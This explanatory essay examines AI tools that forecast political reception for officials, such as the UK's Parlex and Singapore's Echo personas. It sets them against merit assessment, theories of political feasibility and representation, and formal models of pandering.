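# AI Advice to Officials: Forecasting Political Reception and Assessing Merit

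## The AI tools that forecast political reactions for officials

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to estimate, before they announce a policy, how legislators or the public will receive it. Such a reception forecast predicts how a particular audience will react to a policy option, while a merit assessment judges how good the option would be if adopted, based on stated aims and evidence. Officials need the forecast because a sound bill that cannot pass achieves little, and they need the assessment because a popular bill may fail once it is law. The worry is that the new tools make forecasts so quick and cheap that institutions will come to favour popular options over sound ones. But ministers and civil servants have always guessed at reactions, often wrongly, and a better forecast might show them that a good option has more support than they feared.

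British civil servants use an AI tool called Parlex to study Parliament. An official working on a 20mph speed limit, for example, could use it to predict how members of Parliament (MPs) would react. According to BOOM's news report *UK Introduces AI Tool To Gauge MPs' Stance On Policies*, Parlex can analyse a summary of the policy and base its predictions on MPs' past contributions in Parliament. The Incubator for AI, a team of developers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the tool. The government presented it in January 2025 as part of a package of AI tools called Humphrey.

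### How Parlex produces an answer

DSIT published the fullest account of the mechanism, a transparency record titled *Parlex*, on 16 December 2025. Parlex combines semantic search with a language model.

Semantic search looks for passages close in meaning to the query, rather than passages containing the same words. A speech about children hurt by cars on residential streets is relevant to a 20mph limit, but a keyword search for "20mph" would miss it if the speaker never mentioned the figure. Semantic search software uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors. Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions, with speeches on road safety in one region and speeches on fisheries in another.

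Every day Parlex takes in new material from Parliament's public data services, chiefly Hansard, the official report of debates, and the written questions that members put to ministers. It converts the text into vectors and stores them in an index. When the official types a query, the software converts it into a vector too. The k-nearest neighbours algorithm then compares the query with the stored passages and returns the k closest, where k is a number the developers choose. A common measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The official sees a ranked list of items, each with a date, a relevance score and a link to the original.

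If the official wants a summary, Parlex then uses a language model to write one. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions. Parlex uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a version from August 2024 that is now several generations old. The software puts the retrieved passages into the model's prompt, along with each speaker's party, constituency and role and, if the official supplies them, the official's own role and task. DSIT did not train the model on parliamentary material. The summary cites the passages so that the official can check it against them. It can still misstate them, and the interface puts a pink border around AI-generated text as a reminder.

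The software finds what members have said on similar matters, and the official or the model infers how MPs will react to the speed limit. No step has to compute a probability that they will oppose it. This inference has several weak points. A basic nearest-neighbour search returns its k passages whether or not anyone has debated the subject, so for a really new idea it returns the closest old arguments, however distant. It finds nothing on speed limits from members who have never spoken about them, although their votes count as much as anyone else's. The Hansard data start in 2020, and an MP who first won a seat at the July 2024 election had less than eighteen months of speeches on file when DSIT published the record. The department also warns users that Parlex may not capture tone or the broader political context, which make up much of what a party manager would want to know.

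### Forecasting system or search engine?

DSIT and its ministers have described Parlex in ways that are hard to reconcile. At the launch they stressed prediction. In text from that month, preserved in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Parlex and Lex*, the Incubator described the tool as a way to forecast parliamentary reactions to proposed policies. For the Renters' Rights Bill, for example, a user can see which members have spoken on the topic before and a summary of their views, sorted into those for and those against. In the press, The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed "Humphrey" to modernize public services* described a "parliamentary vibe check" that would spot pushback from the government's own side, and Holyrood's *UK government launches new AI tools to save public billions* described a tool that would predict MPs' response to new policies.

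The UK government's press release of 21 January 2025, *Shake up of tech and AI usage across NHS*, described Parlex more modestly, as a way to search "decades of debate" (more than the Hansard data in the later record would allow) so that policymakers could "shape their thinking and better manage bills". Policymakers would do the first before settling on a policy and mostly do the second afterwards.

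In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked what data DSIT had used to train Parlex to forecast reactions. In a written answer, *Government: Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Ian Murray (2025) replied that nobody had trained a new model and that the work did not involve "a novel forecasting system". He described Parlex as a tool for searching and analysing existing records to support policy development and parliamentary handling. DSIT went further in its December transparency record, telling users that it does not intend Parlex to predict the outcome of bills, policies or elections and that they should treat it as a starting point, much like a Google search.

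But the older description stayed online. In a copy archived on 2 September 2026, DSIT's project page, *Parlex*, was still titled "Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis" and still offered help in "determining whether a policy will be well-received or face significant opposition" before anyone has formally proposed it.

These statements are partly compatible. Murray was describing the engineering, and the Incubator did put a search index in front of an off-the-shelf language model rather than fit a statistical model to past votes. Predicting whether a bill will pass is also a narrower task than gauging how members feel about it. But how officials use the tool matters more than what it is called. If an official asks which MPs favour a lower speed limit, reads a list sorted for and against, and concludes that the idea will face opposition, the official has used a search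 engine to forecast its reception.

In the transparency record, DSIT lists understanding parliamentary sentiment and "making sure policy is representative of views" among the tasks of bill teams, the civil servants who take a bill through Parliament. The second phrase could mean checking that a policy deals with concerns members have raised, which is ordinary democratic practice. It could also mean adjusting the policy until it matches what members have already said, in which case the forecast affects the policy's content as well as how ministers present it. The department's list of risks covers missed search results, faulty summaries, stale data, heavy traffic and users who misread the output, but not officials who trim a policy to fit the forecast. That omission is natural for a search engine, but it is a rather large gap if officials use the tool for forecasting.

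The Parlex pilot is small so far, and there is little evidence of its benefits. About 400 civil servants in various departments had registered as pilot users by December 2025, and DSIT classed the tool as a beta or pilot. Answering a question about Humphrey in June 2025, Lord Vallance (2025, *Electronic Government*) gave time savings for three of the other tools but reported only early-stage user testing for Parlex. The project page gives one result, from interviews with three users. They said that researching a parliamentarian took them one to three minutes with Parlex, and guessed that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without it. This doesn't show whether what they learned was correct. The September 2026 copy of the page still says "early-stage user testing", which fits poorly with a pilot of 400, so the page may be out of date. Neither the page nor the record compares a Parlex summary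 with what MPs went on to say or do.

### Simulated citizens

*Before It Goes Public* (2026), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), describes Echo, an app the agency built for officers who are about to publish an announcement. The officer pastes in a draft, and the app generates possible reactions from a set of AI personas, each with a different Singaporean profile. Each persona is a synthetic respondent, which is a language model prompted to answer as a particular kind of person would. Some vendors sell synthetic respondents under the name "digital twins".

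In the simplest version, the prompt gives a few facts about an imaginary person, such as age, job and income, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text, which can easily produce a stereotype. GovTech's team tried to avoid this by basing the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so that their reactions trace back to opinions Singaporeans have voiced. Echo also reviews pictures. As a cautionary example, the team cites a British government poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women teaching, cleaning and minding children while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The public saw it as a message about housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

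GovTech Singapore ran a test with a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion top-up over three years for the Progressive Wage Credit Scheme. Under the scheme, the government shares the cost of pay rises for workers earning up to $3,000 a month. One persona, a small-business owner, objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on manpower, as employers had done in earlier focus groups. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change structurally once the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording about what support employers will get and when might deal with the business owner's complaint, but the team recognised that the structural question is about the policy itself.

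This small example counts in favour of the tools. A tool for testing wording turned up a question about merit while the text was still a draft, namely whether the scheme would have any lasting effect once the funding ended. GovTech suggests that officers might explain such an issue more clearly, raise it internally or test it with a focus group. But this was a demonstration on a sample text, so it doesn't show whether officers facing a deadline would refer the question to the people who design the scheme or just add a reassuring paragraph.

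GovTech's rule is that the personas produce hypotheses, not conclusions. An officer who treats a simulated reaction as evidence of public opinion is misusing the tool, which is meant to make focus groups sharper, not fewer. The rule is sensible, but officers will be tempted to break it, because the agency built Echo to avoid the months that a focus group can take. In *AI use needs a cautionary pause* (IPS Commons, 2026), Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies predict that organisations will conduct fewer interviews and spend less time on the ground once they learn that AI can simulate the public. They accept that simulation can give a useful early sense of possible reactions, but they object that people often reveal the important part of an opinion only in answer to a follow-up question, and that a confident-looking output can hide incomplete or outdated profiles.

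Companies also sell simulations of public opinion. Pereira and Xing recall that in March 2026 the American news company Axios cited "findings" from Aaru, an AI startup, about public trust in doctors and nurses. The findings turned out to be computer simulations, and Aaru had surveyed no real people. Other products simulate policymakers instead of the public. A careful buyer of these would not rely on the seller's accuracy claims, but would compare the simulated answers with votes and decisions made after the model's training ended.

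AI can also help officials judge a policy's merits. Policy Atlas, from the British innovation charity Nesta, gathers evidence on what works. The official considering the speed limit could use it to look for what happened to injuries, traffic and journey times in places that lowered the limit, whereas a Parlex search would bring up what MPs have said about doing so. Semantic search and language models can serve either purpose, depending on the documents searched and the question the official thinks to ask.

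### What whips already knew

Marie Le Conte, a journalist who writes about Westminster politics, was unimpressed by Parlex when it appeared. In *The dark lessons of AI*, she points out that the government already has whips (the MPs who manage party discipline) and special advisers (the political appointees who work for ministers). A good whip can tell a minister which MPs are likely to rebel, why, and whether anyone can talk them out of it. Le Conte doubts that a yes-or-no prediction based on an MP's voting history is worth the effort.

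She is partly wrong about the tool, which draws on speeches and written questions and can summarise the reasons members have given. Her main point still holds, because a promise to a local party, a grudge against a minister or a hope of promotion will rarely appear in Hansard, and a whip may know about all of them. A minister facing a close vote next week would do better to ask the whip.

But a whip's knowledge is scarce, and an official with a half-formed idea is unlikely to get much of it. Once an AI system is running, each extra query is quick and inexpensive, so an official can try ten versions of a policy while the idea is still taking shape, where a whip might have patience for one. The techniques are spreading, too. The Incubator has published *Parliament MCP Server*, open-source software that connects AI assistants to parliamentary data, and a lobbyist or opposition researcher with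 some technical skill can run it as well as a civil servant can. Ministers can also question a language model themselves. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, thinks better-informed ministers should be able to challenge their officials constructively, but warns that they may grow attached to superficial talking points and make it harder for officials to give good advice.

The timing of a forecast probably matters most. If it arrives while an official is still deciding which options to write up, the official may drop an unpopular one before anybody has assessed its merit, and nobody more senior need ever hear of it. When the whips object to a speed limit after officials have written up the options, the minister can still read the case for it before dropping it. An early forecast can also help a proposal. An official who learns in the first week that rural MPs dislike blanket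 speed limits has time to look for evidence from rural roads, or to draft an exemption, long before the vote.

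## What merit and political reception mean, and where they overlap

An official might drop the 20mph limit because rural MPs would vote against it, or because drivers would ignore it. Both reasons depend on forecasting how people will react, but the MPs' reaction affects only whether the limit becomes law, while the drivers' reaction affects whether it would prevent any injuries. People use "going down badly" for both kinds of reaction, so the boundary between merit and reception has to be fairly strict.

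Assessing an option's merit means judging how good it would be if adopted, so the chance of defeat in Parliament is irrelevant. Whether people would comply does matter. An analyst who assumes that every driver will obey a 20mph limit, when some will keep driving at 30, will overestimate the injuries it prevents. The policy's aims also have to be explicit, because two people can agree about every effect of the limit and still rank it differently if one cares most about injuries and the other about journey times.

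Reception varies by audience and over time. MPs, drivers and parents may react differently, and the same parents may feel differently a year after the change. The reaction may be an opinion given to a pollster, a vote or a change in behaviour. A useful reception forecast specifies the audience, the date and the kind of reaction. A forecast that "the public won't like it" is so vague on these points that it would be hard to prove wrong.

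### Four ways reception can matter

A bad reception can stop a policy from happening, so reception acts as a constraint. The Incubator's Padfield (2025), in *Why the policy profession must embrace AI*, warns that teams who overlook parliamentary concerns may see their legislation amended or never enacted. This is a good reason to forecast reception, but the chance of passing should appear beside the merit assessment as a separate estimate. If a policy is amended, for example by exempting rural roads from a speed limit, it becomes a new option, and someone has to assess its merit again.

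Reception can also affect a policy's results. The effect of a speed limit depends on whether drivers slow down, and that of a vaccination programme on whether parents accept the vaccine, so these reactions belong in the merit assessment. The analyst needs to forecast what people will do, which can differ from what they think of the policy. People may obey a rule they dislike, or approve of a vaccine but never book an appointment.

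A reaction can also be evidence, either of what people value or of something the analysts have missed. Suppose residents object that a proposed bus lane would cut off the only level route to a clinic. If they are right, the objection matters even if only three people raise it. Such evidence belongs in the merit assessment. A synthetic respondent, such as one of GovTech's personas, can raise the same objection, which is worth checking but isn't evidence until someone has looked at the route.

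Finally, reception can end an official's career. *The Scientific Study of Constituency Representation* opens with remarks that members of the US House of Representatives made to the political scientist Richard Fenno in the 1970s. One of them favoured gun control but had a district overwhelmingly against it: "So I decided a long time ago not to hassle that issue." The district's opposition threatened the member's seat, but that threat was not evidence about what gun control would do, so it should stay out of the merit assessment. Another member told Fenno of casting unpopular votes and getting away with it, because constituents trusted the member enough to listen to an explanation. So the same vote can be much riskier for one politician's career than for another's.

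However, politicians can legitimately consider the risk to their own careers. Elections restrain them partly because they fear losing, and a minister who loses office can no longer pass other policies. A minister whose real concern is those other policies can explain the risk to them, and colleagues can then examine it.

AI tools can mix these roles by design. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a language model drafted a strategy for reducing violent crime. Virtual stakeholders judged the draft against their main concerns and suggested changes. The model kept the changes that better satisfied the requirements overall, which covered policy objectives, limited resources, risk and stakeholders' needs, and the cycle repeated. The researchers found the result much more detailed and closer to the evidence than a strategy the model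 wrote from a simple request, but they recommend such drafts only as a starting point for discussion. If the model drops a provision during this process, a reader of the final draft can't tell whether the provision would have failed to reduce crime or a stakeholder objected to it.

### Two hard cases

A vaccine programme shows why a merit assessment cannot ignore reception. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between two vaccines against the same disease. Vaccine X prevents 90% of cases among children who receive it, but only half of parents would accept it. Vaccine Y prevents only 70%, but 80% of parents would accept it. Leaving aside the protection vaccinated children give others, X would prevent 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5) and Y would prevent 56% (0.7 × 0.8). An analyst who refused on principle to consider parents' views would choose X, which would prevent fewer cases.

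The ministry can change the parents' minds, though. If visits from nurses raised acceptance of X to 65%, X would prevent 58.5% of cases, more than Y. A fair comparison therefore covers whole programmes, including the work of earning trust and its cost.

Anyone can call an unpopular policy ineffective on the ground that people will resist it, so an assessment of merit could end up measuring popularity. To prevent this, analysts can count predicted resistance only when they can explain how it would change the policy's results. For example, an analyst can test the claim that half of parents will decline an injection, but would need to specify what people will do in "a backlash" before counting it.

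The harder case is an unpopular minority right. Suppose a small religious group asks a town council for permission to open a cemetery, and most residents object. Some say the site floods, which is a reason to check the drainage. Others say they don't want people of that faith in the town. Their objection is good evidence of what they want, so an analyst who simply added up everyone's satisfaction would count it, and with enough hostile residents the sum would go against the cemetery.

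The argument against counting a majority's hostile wishes about a minority seems stronger than the argument for it, at least where equal treatment is among the stated aims. If those wishes count, a minority's right loses value as the majority grows more hostile, so it gives the least protection where the minority needs it most. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) describes how a value can act as a side constraint, so that respecting it rules out outcomes that would otherwise be achievable. If equal treatment works this way, no amount of local dislike makes a refusal the better option. There is still a serious argument for counting such wishes, because officials who may disregard some of them get to decide whose wishes are respectable, and they could easily abuse that power.

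The cemetery also complicates the rule about causes. If residents would harass mourners, an honest assessment has to include that harm. But if the harm simply counts against the cemetery, people can block the cemetery by threatening harassment. It is better to assess the cemetery together with the policing it would need, which treats public hostility as a problem that costs money to manage.

Majorities have also changed their minds about rights. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, points out that people could once have asked whether the emancipation of slaves or equality for women was feasible, and that both turned out to be. Early opposition made these reforms harder to achieve but did not reduce their merit.

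### What political feasibility means

Policy analysts tried to forecast political reactions long before language models existed. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, proposed using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Dror treated political feasibility partly as an actor's power to influence policy and partly as a probability distribution for each alternative, and stressed that the range of feasible alternatives changes over time. Meltsner (1972) covered the subject in *Political feasibility and policy analysis*, published in *Public Administration Review*.

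The case for including politics in analysis is that leaving it out can mislead. *Political feasibility and policy analysis* (1991), which shares its title with Meltsner's article, argues that most analytical techniques give political factors no weight and so obscure conflicts between interests. For instance, a single figure for net benefit can hide that one group loses while another gains.

But it is easy to call a policy "politically infeasible" when one dislikes it. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, objected that people used the phrase loosely and often confused it with political cost or political opportunity. For Majone, a proposal is feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, and an analyst who calls it infeasible should be ready to identify the constraint, such as a shortage of political resources, a limit on how a policy may distribute costs and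 benefits, or a feature of the institutions. Each kind of constraint calls for a different response. Someone who calls the speed limit infeasible might mean that the government has no political capital to spare for it, that rural drivers would bear too much of the burden, or that the decision belongs to local councils.

In 2012 Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, set out two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full. The binary test rules an outcome out if bringing it about would breach a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. Few real proposals fail it. The scalar test ranks outcomes by how probable it is that an actor will bring them about if the actor tries, given soft constraints such as culture, the economy and existing institutions. In her own paper Lawford-Smith writes the scalar version as

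SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

where SF(O) is the scalar feasibility of outcome O, and maxA is the action that gives O its best chance. If a minister's best plan is to try the speed limit in a few willing towns first, its feasibility is the chance of success by that plan. The chance of success after a surprise announcement may be much lower, but it is the wrong figure.

The condition "if the actor tries" also means that a risk to the actor's own career doesn't make an option less feasible for that actor. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint but excludes the actor's own, because being unwilling to do something doesn't show that a person can't do it. So backbenchers' reluctance makes a bill less feasible for a minister, but the minister's own fear of losing a seat does not, even if the fear is reasonable. For a civil servant advising the minister, however, the minister's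 reluctance is also a constraint. An option can therefore look infeasible to every adviser when the only obstacle is the minister's unwillingness to try.

Hamlin finds the account plausible but thinks much of the difficulty remains in saying what counts as a constraint and what counts as trying. He adds that actions may each be feasible alone but not together. A government with time for only one transport bill can pass the speed limit or a bus reform but not both, and separate forecasts for each bill would not show this.

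A later government may repeal what an earlier one passed, so adoption is only part of feasibility. Lawford-Smith asks whether an outcome would be reasonably stable, and *The Political Analyst's Toolbox*, a Princeton teaching text, lists political sustainability alongside feasibility. Political feasibility here means the chance that an option can be adopted and kept in place, given who must agree to it. Lawford-Smith's formula can also cover compliance if O is the final result, such as fewer injuries. An analyst can include compliance in feasibility or assess it separately, as long as drivers who disobey are counted only once.

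### Combining merit with the chance of passing

Suppose a minister can propose one of three options, the percentages are each option's chance of passing and surviving, and defeat leaves things as they are, with a value of zero.

| Option | Value if adopted | Chance of passing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| B | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| C | 20 | 95% | 19 |

A ranks first on merit alone, and C ranks first on reception alone. Multiplying each value by its probability puts B first, as a reasoned compromise. An official who recommends B on these figures has not betrayed the public by passing over the best policy.

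The answer depends on the forecast, however, because A overtakes B once A's chance of passing exceeds 42%. If persuasion could raise that chance to 50%, A would be worth 50 and would be the better choice, so it is a mistake to treat reception as fixed. A better forecast could also change the choice. If officials had guessed 30% from a few loud critics when A's true chance was 45%, an accurate forecast would move them towards A, the option with the most merit.

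A practical reason to keep the two assessments apart until the end is to avoid double counting, which can distort the ranking of options. Suppose an analyst knows that MPs dislike A and quietly marks its value down from 100 to 60. Someone else then multiplies 60 by the 30% chance of passing and gets 18. A now ranks below even C because its unpopularity has been counted twice.

The table also covers only a single attempt. If the minister could try A, then B if A was defeated, the plan would be worth 30 + (0.7 × 0.7 × 60) = 59.4, more than any option alone. Even if A's defeat cut B's chance of passing to 30%, the plan would be worth 42.6, still slightly better than starting with B. But a government with a crowded timetable may not get a second attempt, and a humiliating defeat may do it more damage than the loss of one bill.

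If an early forecast has already kept A off the list, nobody can do these sums, and nobody will ask what it would take to persuade twelve or thirteen more people in every hundred, or a handful of MPs.

### Voters' wishes and the representative's judgement

The table presents the official's estimate of merit as correct and everyone else's opinion as an obstacle. Someone who believes in democracy may well object that the public might be right to prefer C, or might be entitled to it even if it is wrong. Political theorists have debated this for centuries by asking whether representatives should act as delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, or as trustees, who follow their own judgement of what is best.

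The classic statement of the trustee's case is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, from November 1774. A fellow candidate had told the city's voters that they could issue binding instructions to their member. Burke replied that their wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. His best argument was that members of Parliament hear evidence and objections that distant voters have not heard, and he asked "what sort of reason is that, in which the determination precedes the discussion". The same objection can be made to dropping a proposal because of a forecast, before anyone has debated it.

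Pitkin (1967) explains in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke believed interests exist objectively, apart from anyone's wishes. Burke's position rests on this belief, because if interests are objective, a careful representative can discover them and voters can be mistaken about them.

Defenders of the delegate view reply that representatives can be mistaken too, and that their mistakes tend to serve their own interests. People know things about their own lives that no legislator knows, and they have to live with the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate view most closely with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Burke himself conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. Many policy choices are at least partly matters of will. For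 example, no expert can prove how many minutes of driving time a town should give up to prevent one serious injury.

Pitkin thought both sides were right about what representation means. A representative must act in the interest of the represented and be responsive to their wishes, though this need not mean always obeying them. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld later argued that the old debate merges three separate questions: whose good lawmakers aim at, whose judgement they rely on, and how much the prospect of sanctions, such as losing an election, affects what they do. A reception forecast could change any of these without changing the others. For example, a minister may still aim at the good of the whole country but rely more on a simulated public's view of what that good is.

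Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, also describes anticipatory representation, in which politicians act on what they think voters will reward at the next election rather than on what they promised at the last one. This gives them a respectable reason to pass a policy that people dislike today but will value once they have lived with it. These politicians need a forecast of how voters will see the policy at the next election, rather than of next week's headlines. Mansbridge judges anticipatory representation by deliberative standards, which include whether voters and politicians learn from each other between elections.

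Neither delegates nor trustees have good reason to let a forecast replace a merit assessment. Trustees need the assessment to form a judgement, and can use the forecast to see what they will have to explain. Delegates need to know what their constituents want, but synthetic respondents only simulate constituents' answers, and real constituents can hardly choose between options without being told what each would do. Civil servants have a further reason for restraint, since nobody elected them to decide between the voters' wishes and the minister's judgement, and an adviser who drops an unpopular option early makes part of that decision.

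### The argument for the worry

The worry that AI forecasts will draw institutions away from sound options can now be stated as an argument with five premises. The argument also assumes that officials' judgment is usually a better guide to merit than the forecast. Where it is a worse guide, drawing officials away from the option they prefer may benefit the public.

1. **Officials shift towards the options that a reception forecast favours.** If they read the forecast and carry on as before, the tools waste a little money and do no further harm.

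2. **The shift leads them away from options they judge better.** Moving from A to B because B has the higher expected value does not count, since the official has weighed merit and feasibility and chosen sensibly. Pandering, which means choosing the option the public favours while believing that another would serve it better, is the clearest case that does.

3. **AI strengthens the shift.** It might do so by making forecasts cheaper, earlier or more convincing. The proper comparison is with the guesses officials already make, so an AI forecast that corrects an unduly gloomy guess would weaken the shift.

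4. **The forecast is no good guide to considered opinion,** meaning what people think after receiving balanced information and discussing it. If it were a good guide, following it would be much easier to defend, especially for someone who thinks representatives should act as delegates.

5. **Existing checks do not offset the shift.** Ministers can ask for the options their officials left out, Parliament can question the evidence, and voters can punish a policy that fails. These checks work best on choices that leave a record, and an option that an official drops in the first week may leave none.

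## Pandering: choosing the popular option believed to be worse

Earl Warren, governor of California, seems to have pandered while running for re-election in 1950. He had denounced a plan to require loyalty oaths from the state university's academics, but seven months later he championed the Levering Act, which made all state employees swear that they were not Communists. Polls showed that the public was frightened and favoured anti-Communist laws. In an article for Stanford's business school, Snyder (2011) reports the political economist Kenneth Shotts's view that Warren's later writings show he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

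Few politicians leave such a confession. This one came later, when the man was famous for defending civil liberties and had some reason to remember having doubts. Because politicians' beliefs are hard to observe, researchers have studied pandering mainly with formal models, which show when a sensible politician facing sensible voters would pander.

### How voters come to reward the wrong choice

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts published the best-known model in 2001. An executive chooses between two policies, and voters favor the one they think more likely to serve their interests. The executive knows more than the voters about which policy is better, but executives vary in competence. Voters see the choice and may learn before the election whether it was right. They then keep the incumbent or elect a challenger, depending on who seems more competent.

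Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, give a worked example. Voters think there is a 60% chance that regulating some industry is right and a 40% chance that leaving it alone is. Half of politicians are experts who always know the right policy, and the other half are "normal" politicians whose information is right 75% of the time. A normal politician whose information points against regulation can be about 67% confident that regulation is wrong, even after allowing for the voters' view, so voters would want that politician to leave the industry alone.

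Suppose every politician acts honestly. Experts then regulate 60% of the time and normal politicians 55% (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), because normal politicians' errors bring their rate closer to 50%. Voters who see a politician make the popular choice, which is to regulate, therefore raise their estimate that the politician is an expert from 50% to 52%. If they see the unpopular choice, they lower it to 47%. Those few points could decide a close race, so a normal politician who badly wants to win has a reason to regulate even when their own evidence favours not regulating.

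With the same numbers, voters who trust politicians to be honest conclude that an unpopular choice was probably right. Their confidence in leaving the industry alone rises from 40% to 82%, yet they think a little less of the politician who chose that policy.

Normal politicians in this example would not pander every time. If they did, only experts would make the unpopular choice, and voters would start to admire politicians who made it. Normal politicians pander just often enough to make it harder for voters to tell them from experts, so voters get worse decisions and learn less about whom to keep in office.

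In the 2001 model, an executive has a reason to pander only when the race is close, because the choice of policy can then decide the election by itself. An executive far ahead of the challenger will win with either policy unless it visibly fails, and one far behind can win only if the policy visibly succeeds. Both do best by choosing the policy they think will work, even if it is unpopular.

An executive may also choose an unpopular policy while believing it is worse, in order to look competent. Canes-Wrone and colleagues called this fake leadership. Suppose an executive who is far behind thinks the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right, but voters have only a 30% chance of learning how it turned out before the election. That gives an 18% chance of a proven success. The unpopular policy has a 40% chance of being right, but its results are dramatic and voters have an 80% chance of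 seeing them in time, which gives a 32% chance. A reception forecast would help this executive too, by identifying which option the public dislikes.

### The burden of proof on unpopular choices

Scott Ashworth and Shotts extended this work in 2010 to ask whether news media reduce pandering. In their model, Snyder reports, voters keep an incumbent who made the popular choice "unless he is proved wrong", but keep one who made the unpopular choice only "if he is proved right". Such a rule can be reasonable, as Gersen and Stephenson's numbers show. If voters don't learn the results, they rate a politician who made the popular choice slightly above an average challenger and one who made the unpopular choice slightly below. After either choice, a proven success raises their estimate of the chance that the politician is an expert to 57%, and a proven failure lowers it to zero, because experts in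 this example never fail.

Ashworth and Shotts found that good reporting usually discourages pandering, because voters learn which policy was right. But even unbiased commentators make mistakes, and a politician may fear that they will wrongly condemn a sound but unpopular policy. A "yes man" press, which criticises the incumbent only on overwhelming evidence, can remove that fear and so occasionally produce better decisions.

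### What a better forecast changes

None of these papers is about AI forecasts, but a simple calculation, much cruder than their models, can show what a forecast would add. An official who cares only about re-election thinks policy X is better than policy Y, and is right with probability r. Voters learn the results before the election with probability q. According to a reception forecast, Y is the popular option. The forecast is correct with probability f, and if it is wrong, X is the popular one. Voters apply Ashworth and Shotts's rule.

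If the forecast is correct, an official who chooses Y wins unless voters learn that it was wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − qr. An official who chooses X wins only if voters learn that it was right, which gives qr. So Y has an advantage of 1 − 2qr. If the forecast is wrong, Y wins with probability q(1 − r) and X with probability 1 − q(1 − r), so Y's advantage is 2q(1 − r) − 1, which is never positive when r is above one half. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives Y's overall electoral advantage:

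f(1 − 2qr) + (1 − f)(2q(1 − r) − 1)

Suppose an official is right nine times in ten (r = 0.9) and voters have a 40% chance of seeing the results in time (q = 0.4). If the forecast is no better than chance (f = 0.5), the advantage of choosing Y is −0.32, so the official is more likely to be re-elected by choosing X, the policy they believe in. If the forecast is 90% reliable (f = 0.9), the advantage is +0.16, so choosing Y raises the chance of re-election by 16 percentage points even though Y has only one chance in ten of being the better policy. The advantage becomes positive when f rises above about 0.77.

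The table shows how reliable the forecast has to be, for the same official, before Y becomes the safer choice.

| Chance that voters see results in time (q) | Reliability above which Y is safer (f) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | never |

Officials are therefore most tempted to follow a forecast and pander when results are slow to appear. Disaster prevention is a good example, since the government pays at once and the benefit may be a flood that does little damage ten years later. *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure*, which discusses such spending, cites earlier research in which voters failed to reward politicians for investments that could reduce disaster harm. If voters have a 60% chance of seeing the results, even a perfect forecast gives this official no reason to pander. An official who is less sure of X is easier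 to tempt. With r at two thirds, the figure for Gersen and Stephenson's normal politician, the chance that voters see the results, q, has to reach 75% to remove the temptation.

The official's choice depends on how much they trust the forecast, which can differ from how accurate it is. An official who is 90% confident in a mediocre forecast will pander as readily as one who is equally confident in an excellent one.

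The same formula also supports forecasting. Suppose an official is already pandering because a few angry letters have made them 90% sure that the public prefers Y. If a good forecast then shows a 90% chance that the public prefers X, f falls to 0.1 and the advantage of Y falls to −0.80, so the official can choose X, which they believed was better all along. Better information about public opinion therefore leads officials to pander if they were unsure what the public wanted, but stops them from pandering if they were confidently wrong. Field experiments with legislators can help show which kind of official is more common.

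Two other models give mixed answers on whether voters gain when politicians know more about them. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, extends the 2001 model to events outside a politician's control, such as the 2014 fall of Georgia's currency, which turned voters against a government that could have done little to prevent it. A politician who sees such an event coming can anticipate the voters' mood. If the event is large enough, no policy choice will affect the election, so the politician has no reason to pander. After a moderately bad event, the politician may pander as a last attempt to win re-election, and after a moderately good one, as insurance against a mistake. Foresight removes some pandering, but Devdariani finds that it leaves voters worse off overall, partly because they choose less well whom to re-elect.

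*Should Politicians be Informed?* (2024) deals with candidates who offer public goods to particular groups. Uninformed candidates often offer these goods to people who have little need of them, and better data can correct this. But when the budget is large or the good matters little to voters, informed candidates both target the same small group of swing voters, and voters as a whole would be better off if the candidates knew less.

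### Which decisions to shield from elections

If re-election tempts officials to pander, one remedy is to give some decisions to people who do not face re-election. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares three ways of making two successive decisions: a referendum on each, an elected politician who must win re-election between them, and a "judge", meaning any official who keeps the job for both without facing a vote. In the model, officials know which action is best for the public, but some have interests opposed to the public's.

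Let p be the probability that the popular action is right, and π the probability that an official shares the public's interests. Two referendums produce 2p right decisions on average, and a judge who makes both decisions produces 2π. Suppose a politician strongly wants to stay in office, and voters cannot evaluate the first decision before the election. The politician takes the popular action first and follows their own preference after re-election, which produces p + π. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.8, the referendums produce 1.2 right decisions, the politician 1.4 and the judge 1.6. The politician's total is always the average of the other two, so either the referendums or the judge will do better unless all three tie.

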